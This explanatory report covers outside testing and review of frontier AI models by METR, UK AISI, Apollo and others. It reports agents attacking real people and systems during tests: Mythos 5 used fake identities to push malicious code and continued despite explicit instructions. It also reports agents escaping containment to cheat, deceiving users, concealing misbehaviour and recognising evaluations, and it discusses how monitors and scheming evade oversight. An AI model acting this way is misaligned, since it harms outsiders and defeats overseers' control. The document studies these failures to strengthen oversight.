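Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack in that set of experiments. The researchers think this may partly be because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A steering experiment could help settle that. Anthropic can run one on its own models, but an outsider without equivalent access has to trust Anthropic's report of the result, so the argument for access parity is strongest here.

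### What companies stand to lose

The worst outcome for a company is the theft of a model's weights, because whoever has them can run the model without the company's filters, and the company can't take them back. A company can give white-box access without handing over the weights, but Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Even log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and aspects of its design.

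The leading evaluators work with several competing companies, so their staff may also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, or lose control of a list of prompts that defeat the company's safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven groups: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, ways around the safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. They developed the list through workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. The list is useful, but its severity ratings are based on expert judgement rather than measured frequencies.

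Securing this access adds to the staff time that outside testing takes, and the people who know how to do it are often busy with other security work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the lab and evaluator don't have to negotiate from scratch.

### How companies and evaluators protect access

A company can give evaluators much grey-box and white-box access while keeping the weights on its servers. The evaluator sends a request through an API, such as "run this prompt and return the activations from layer 20", and gets back only the result. The company can log every request, limit each account to what the evaluator needs, and set the account to expire on an agreed date. Cryptographic methods and secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a computer) could protect both sides' secrets, but they are still too slow or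 awkward for routine use on large models.

Evaluators can go to the company to examine its most sensitive material. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over six days. Embedded teams use the same arrangement for longer periods.

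Evaluators also have to protect the information they receive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as the name of a meeting on a room-booking screen, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a model.

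These rules limit what the people who know most about unreleased models can tell the public. METR asks its staff not to use private information when commenting on companies, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to having a certain ability.

### METR's two security incidents

METR described its security controls publicly in February 2026. In March, an attacker got around them through a system they didn't cover.

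METR (2026) explains that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the researcher's app, built largely with AI-written code, silently turned the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal the key, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

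METR was slow to notice the attacker because it was used to seeing heavy usage and strange error messages when it ran large evaluations. The developer had also given it free access, so METR saw no unexpected charges and had no spending limit to stop the attacker.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed one of its databases through a public website. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive data from other models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR says the attackers incidentally probed that part of the system, but it found no sign that they discovered the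 flaw or saw any private data.

METR calls both incidents near misses. It believes neither exposed sensitive information to an attacker, and its outside security consultant checked its findings on the first. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

Companies can reasonably cite these incidents as a reason for caution, since METR handles confidential material for several companies and made fairly ordinary mistakes in both cases. But the damage was limited because the stolen key worked only for public models and the researcher had no sensitive access. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. The incidents therefore support separating systems and limiting permissions more than they support keeping evaluators out.

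### The UK institute's July 2026 test

Outside testing can also endanger people who have nothing to do with AI. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise from July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the companies' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access so it could measure what they could do in conditions like a real attacker's.

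In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

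AISI had left the internet open to the agents, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had never told them not to use the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the exercise as it ran. AISI discovered the activity through general network security on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

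AISI's follow-up study also shows that some kinds of access can mislead evaluators. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the worst run until just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

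An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have been reassured. Reading the model's reasoning would have helped only partly, because it often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave poor reasons for thinking so. A monitor that accepts such reasoning may let the attack through.

The study also used tiered confidentiality. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

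Outside testing has led to other accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by a single outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but by mistake it did. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Bringing all testing in-house would not remove the danger, since an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed environment during one of the company's own evaluations. Still, Anthropic says that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

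Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. Testers who work with reduced safeguards must now keep the test off the internet by default, check that the task is solvable, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. They must also state the limits of the exercise in the prompt and use a live monitor that ends any run that exceeds them. UK AISI also paused its riskiest tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October it could resume most of its work with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The three attacks that Mythos 5 carried out despite an explicit instruction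 are a good reason to follow that advice.

Tighter containment makes tests somewhat less informative. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested in a sealed environment may seem less capable than it would be when attackers use it. A sealed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

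## Can a company run the tests itself while outsiders check the work?

A company can run the tests itself and ask outsiders to check its work, which avoids giving them access to a dangerous model. The company already has the unreleased model, the computing power and the people who trained the model. Outside reviewers need much less equipment than testers do.

Reviewers can examine a test method while the company still has time to change it, as METR and others did for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025. They can also examine a finished argument about a model's risks. METR published three such reviews for Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026.

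### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download their weights and train them further. OpenAI could not add a filter or withdraw the models once people had copies. It also could not learn much by checking whether the released version refused dangerous requests, because an attacker could remove the refusals with a little more training.

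OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then, to make it as capable as possible in each field, they trained one version on specialist biology questions with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

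The researchers wanted to know whether this training could bring the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below High, and the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the version trained for hacking came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks, even with hints. An internal safety group at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area.

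OpenAI chose a method review because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on this scale. An outsider who repeated the training with fewer resources would have learned little about the worst case. This is a good reason for OpenAI to do the training, but a weaker reason for it to do all the testing, since an outsider can test a fine-tuned model without having trained it. SecureBio did this and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, which had not been given the extra training, but was less reliable than o3.

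### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI brought in METR, SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang, after trying the method on another model, o4-mini. They read an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from the o4-mini tests. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI received their advice before running the gpt-oss-120b experiments.

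The scope was narrow. METR (2025) explains that a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either help draw out dangerous abilities or add a test. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so rating a model below High depended largely on a low score on this one test. METR wanted OpenAI to check that the test was sound and to train gpt-oss on similar material, since a model might do badly only because nobody had prepared it for the task.

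OpenAI did both. It fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and ran all the models again. It had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. It also added a new test based on procedures that were not available online. The model still fell short of the experts, and the extra training made this result stronger evidence of its limits. METR could not have helped improve the evidence in this way if OpenAI had asked for a review only after the final run.

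METR sorted its 17 recommendations by type and counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes 8 of 17, although METR also cites a figure of 9 from OpenAI's model card. According to the card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they considered urgent. These counts are a rough guide at best, because adding a sentence about the expert baselines counts as much as building a new training set.

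OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations. One recommendation was to run every test several times and keep the model's best answer, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information. Keeping it seems reasonable, and shows why a company shouldn't aim to adopt every recommendation.

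METR had less success when it asked OpenAI what scores would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check whether OpenAI had set them before seeing the scores. As a compromise, METR suggests that a company could keep updating its thresholds as long as it shows each version to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

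METR published its review on 23 October, eleven weeks after the weights became available. The reviewers had influenced the experiments before the release, but the public could not read METR's criticism until it was too late to recall the model.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a finished argument about sabotage to review. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might weaken the company's safety research, poison the training data of future models, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

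Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic (2025) called the report a pilot for the kind of argument it expected to need for more capable models. Its safety policy did not yet require such an argument, because Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. A bad review would have been embarrassing but would not have put a launch at risk, so we can't learn much from the pilot about how a company would behave when a launch depends on the review.

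METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR its draft report with and without the planned redactions. It also shared a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence for its decision about the threshold. METR was allowed to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

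METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist similar to the one OpenAI had filled in for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say, for instance, whether it had trained the model in a way that might silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether anyone had seen the model do badly on a test on purpose. METR then asked for more detail in five areas:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
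- a "deceptive AI" persona that staff had seen in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective computing power between models
- how far training could have affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence it relied on

The question about the chain of thought led Anthropic to find a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training. The mistake mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published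 more about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR had not inspected any training records to find this. It had asked a question specific enough that Anthropic's staff went back and checked.

METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR managed to interview only one before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview provides very little assurance, but the method could work well with more people, because a company that gave a false answer would risk an employee contradicting it. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give more people a chance to spot an error.

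METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. It disagreed mainly about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model might learn through training to recognise tests, or to avoid mentioning a bad motive, without having to reason about it in writing. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks would then be less reassuring, because these forms of concealment might be simple. METR thought this was unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

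An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion. The two sides settled their differences less neatly than the lower counts make it seem, because some of the issues in the published version were new. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one, though not with every concern. It believed more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but it preferred to publish without further delay.

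### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR began reviewing Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's launch. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages it had removed from the public version, along with a draft of another internal review. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Its list of evidence does not include staff interviews this time.

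Some of the answers settled METR's concerns. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model learns from rewards, for incentives to seek power. METR at first thought the report gave too little information about this scan. Anthropic then privately shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those environments, which did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

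METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it had two major objections to the argument.

METR thought Anthropic relied too heavily on artificial scenarios to test Opus 4.6's alignment. It expected the model to recognise many of them as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

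METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail, so that a test could prove the prediction wrong.

METR said it was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument, and a reviewer would not have it before a launch.

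Anthropic received METR's draft review on 25 February and sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misaligned goals, when such goals might also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly explained what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. Anthropic could fix both by revising the text. Resolving METR's two major objections would take further experiments and better evidence, and both objections remained in the second review.

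METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends reading the review of the original report. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know how well Anthropic can assess its own models, because Anthropic had METR's help with the revised report.

### The automated research review

The same survey became the main subject of METR's next review. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, in which 16 employees had judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding.

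METR started work on 6 March. Anthropic gave it a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR could also use what it had learned from the previous review.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

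The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It opened with a statement that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the most important question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also had reason to doubt the answers because its earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

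Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But following up only with these people could bias the result even without pressure. If another employee had misread the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have corrected the mistake.

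Anthropic also miscounted when it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five never directly answered the question. METR's more accurate version was that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance that it did below 50% and one had not directly answered.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other sciences, without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought that order was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

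Because of these problems, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It ultimately agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Anthropic had also privately supplied some meaningful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not consider it sufficient on its own.

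A reviewer could not rely on the absence of public reports when assessing a model that only the company's staff can use. This was already a practical concern when METR published its review in May, because Anthropic had developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

METR again wrote two versions of its review, but it wrote the updated one without seeing a revised report. It assumed that Anthropic would clarify that a participant had never directly answered the question, and would add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements in the survey question. On that basis, METR removed one significant issue and one minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It still found the evidence inadequate, since neither correction made the survey more informative.

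### What a reviewer can and cannot detect

A reviewer with the right expertise can find weak reasoning by reading the argument closely. Seeing that "less than 50%" is not the same as "very low" doesn't require access to Opus 4.6. Missing tests are also fairly easy to notice, as METR showed when it asked OpenAI for more work on ProtocolQA. Reviewers can also find discrepancies by comparing documents. In March, METR pointed out that the sabotage report gave the survey result as 0 of 16, while the system card disclosed that five people had changed their answers.

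A reviewer who has the full text can check whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. METR thought the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report were reasonable overall, but it found that one passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

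Mistakes in the data are much harder to find. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR also learned about the missing survey answer because Anthropic told it.

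Anthropic volunteered these problems, which is a reason to trust it more, but METR cannot know whether it left anything out. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. The estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic jump in capability, and METR had no direct way to verify them.

METR acknowledged this weakness when it published the pilot review in October 2025. It said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that METR's own practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. A developer could mislead reviewers without inventing data, by sharing only the more reassuring transcripts or leaving out an experiment that went badly. A reviewer without a full record of the company's experiments would have nothing to check the shared material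 against.

A reviewer also starts from the company's choice of which risks to examine. For gpt-oss, OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of the fine-tuning experiments because it thought the model was far from High capability in that area. The review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and releases the new weights for others to develop further. METR distinguishes reviews like these from assessments in which an outsider builds its own case about the risk, and thinks both are necessary.

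In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, because a company that keeps poor records can truthfully report that it found nothing concerning. After reading the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended deliberately trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and its checks on training environments. An outsider would need access to the company's internal systems to do this itself.

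## Does testing just before release come too late?

Outside tests and reviews have mostly covered models that a company was about to release or had just released. By then, the company's staff have often been using the model for weeks. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch.

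METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing before release does little or nothing about several serious risks. A company that has a powerful model, or uses it internally, can endanger people who aren't its customers. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research, even during training. Manufacturers test cars, toys and medicines before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. METR thought the same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

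Theft is possible as soon as the weights exist. A company worried about a model can take it off the market or stop its staff from using it, but somebody could still steal the stored weights. For this reason, METR considers training a model much less reversible than deploying it. However, Delaney and colleagues think a model in internal use is probably no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The risk of theft therefore doesn't make the weeks before release unusually dangerous, but a company should still learn what a model can do early enough to decide how well to guard it.

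Employees can misuse a model before the public can, and they may have access to a helpful-only version. A test run after months of internal use can't prevent misuse during those months. But a company has far fewer employees than customers, and it can vet its employees and log what they do.

The best reason to test earlier is that the model itself could misbehave while the company uses it internally. Agents inside a company may have access to training infrastructure, safety tests and security controls that customers cannot reach. An agent could tamper with the training data for the next model, and whoever tested that model before release might not know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because companies use their most capable systems to develop the next ones.

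Some models are never released, so testing just before release misses them. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. In that case, the models that most influence AI research could get the least outside testing.

METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle.

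### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Eighteen months later, an incident at OpenAI illustrated METR's argument. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly trying to cheat on very difficult test questions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had never intended to release.

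The problem began during training. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the communication or its significance. OpenAI discovered the wider activity only after a security alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after its staff noticed the early signs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

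In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that some of the worst risks may appear during internal use, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. It also cited evaluation awareness, which may be a growing problem. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its pre-release assessments, records that in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

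Apollo is right about the research model. OpenAI had no plan to release it, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied. Even if an outsider had tested it through an API, the test would not have covered how well OpenAI's computers were isolated, or whether a warning from one team reached the people who needed it.

The claim is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part in the incident. METR had reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour during its June evaluation. Apollo's assessment found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The two findings are compatible, because an agent may break rules to finish a task without having a hidden long-term goal. Release testing had given some warning of the behaviour but could not show whether OpenAI's controls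 would contain it.

Earlier outside testing might not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But it measured this afterwards, with monitors it had improved using findings from the investigation. An outsider watching the run in June would not have had those monitors. OpenAI's own staff did see some of the signs in time, and we can't know whether an outsider would have taken them more seriously.

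### Why the final version may look better than it is

Apollo Research also thinks a release test can miss problems in the model it examines. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a scheming model with fairly stable goals that could lead to a loss of human control. Apollo argues that researchers would fail to detect such a model only if two things were true. The model would have to be "competently covert", meaning it does nothing obviously bad while the company can oversee it effectively, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for researchers to predict how it would act in other situations.

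A model could become harder to read during training. Suppose that halfway through, it starts writing that it should give its graders the answers they want so that nobody changes its goals. The company notices and trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. The model might give up its goals, or it might keep them and stop writing about them. The final checkpoint could look the same either way, but an earlier one would show that there was something to investigate.

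Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model like this emerge in ordinary development. If a model's scheming were undetectable at every stage, examining the training run would not help.

The OpenAI incident supports only part of Apollo's argument. It is evidence that bad behaviour can become more common during training, but the research model was still visibly misbehaving when OpenAI tested it in July. Joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports the same part. It found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. Neither case shows a tendency that appeared partway through training and was hidden by the end.

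### What a training-run assessment examines

Apollo's proposed remedy focuses on post-training, when a company trains a text-predicting model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Outside evaluators could examine the model's checkpoints from this stage, the data used to train it, or the decisions the company made.

Checkpoint evaluations require the least access to secrets. An outside evaluator can send the company a fixed set of tests to run on intermediate versions of the model and get back the transcripts. The evaluator would learn more with API access to the checkpoints, because it could follow up on strange results. Apollo would look mainly for power-seeking, long-term goals, and a tendency to play along with training to protect those goals. If one of these appeared at one checkpoint and vanished by the next, the evaluator would want to know what happened in between. Apollo is less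 concerned about a temporary rise in ordinary faults, such as ignoring instructions.

A data inspection covers what went into training, including the examples the model learned to imitate, the reinforcement learning environments, the systems that assigned rewards, and records of the model's attempts at its tasks. These can show whether the company rewarded bad behaviour. It is worrying if a model pretends to share its trainers' aims in an artificial test, but much more so if it did this on real training tasks and was rewarded each time, because training would have strengthened the habit.

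The data can also help identify the cause of a problem. A company can replace one faulty dataset fairly easily, but fixing the problem is much harder if hundreds of environments each slightly encourage the same behaviour. Apollo worries that the company's own staff would face pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose and fix. An outsider would have less reason to favour that conclusion.

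In a process review, the company keeps a record of what it noticed during training and how it responded. It might have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, repaired a grader or added new training examples. Each of these decisions can be sensible, but after enough of them the company may have selected a model that is good at passing its checks. For example, a company could avoid training directly on the chain of thought, yet add examples of nicer reasoning every time it found something alarming. If it did this often enough, the effect would be hard to distinguish from training the chain of thought to look good. Nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, so for now a review could more easily describe the pressure on the model than judge it.

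Companies have good reasons to be especially nervous about data inspections. A large dataset is mainly valuable in bulk, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. A new training method is harder to protect, because someone can explain it in a couple of sentences and an evaluator who has learned it can't forget it. Non-disclosure agreements are the usual protection. Apollo suggests practising on an old training run, where a leak would do less harm, or sharing only the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently. The company could also run the evaluator's search prompts itself and return only the scores, although the evaluator would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good prompts.

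Outsiders also lack experience assessing training runs, which makes companies hesitant to share them, and outsiders can't gain that experience without access. Developers already examine their own runs to some degree, and Apollo accepts that they know far more about them than an outsider could. But it argues that developers mainly look for problems that make a model less capable or less usable, and have little commercial reason to search for well-hidden scheming. Apollo intends to offer these assessments itself, so it would benefit if the idea caught on.

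Evaluators can assess a model while it is being trained, whereas a test of the final checkpoint takes up time just before launch. Apollo does not expect training-run assessments to slow releases, which is probably right unless evaluators find a dangerous tendency. The company would then have to choose between fixing it and keeping to its schedule, though it would know about the problem weeks earlier than if it had tested only the final checkpoint.

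### Assessing four companies at once

A training-run assessment still covers only one model. In 2026, METR piloted an entity-based assessment, which can also cover models that a company never plans to release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, called the Frontier Risk Report. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published a single report on all four in May.

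METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without anyone knowing about it or allowing it. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

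When it assessed agents' motives, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on incidents from real use, including some that the companies reported to it privately.

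To assess opportunity, METR looked at the companies' safeguards. The companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. The most advanced models also still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitors could read their reasoning.

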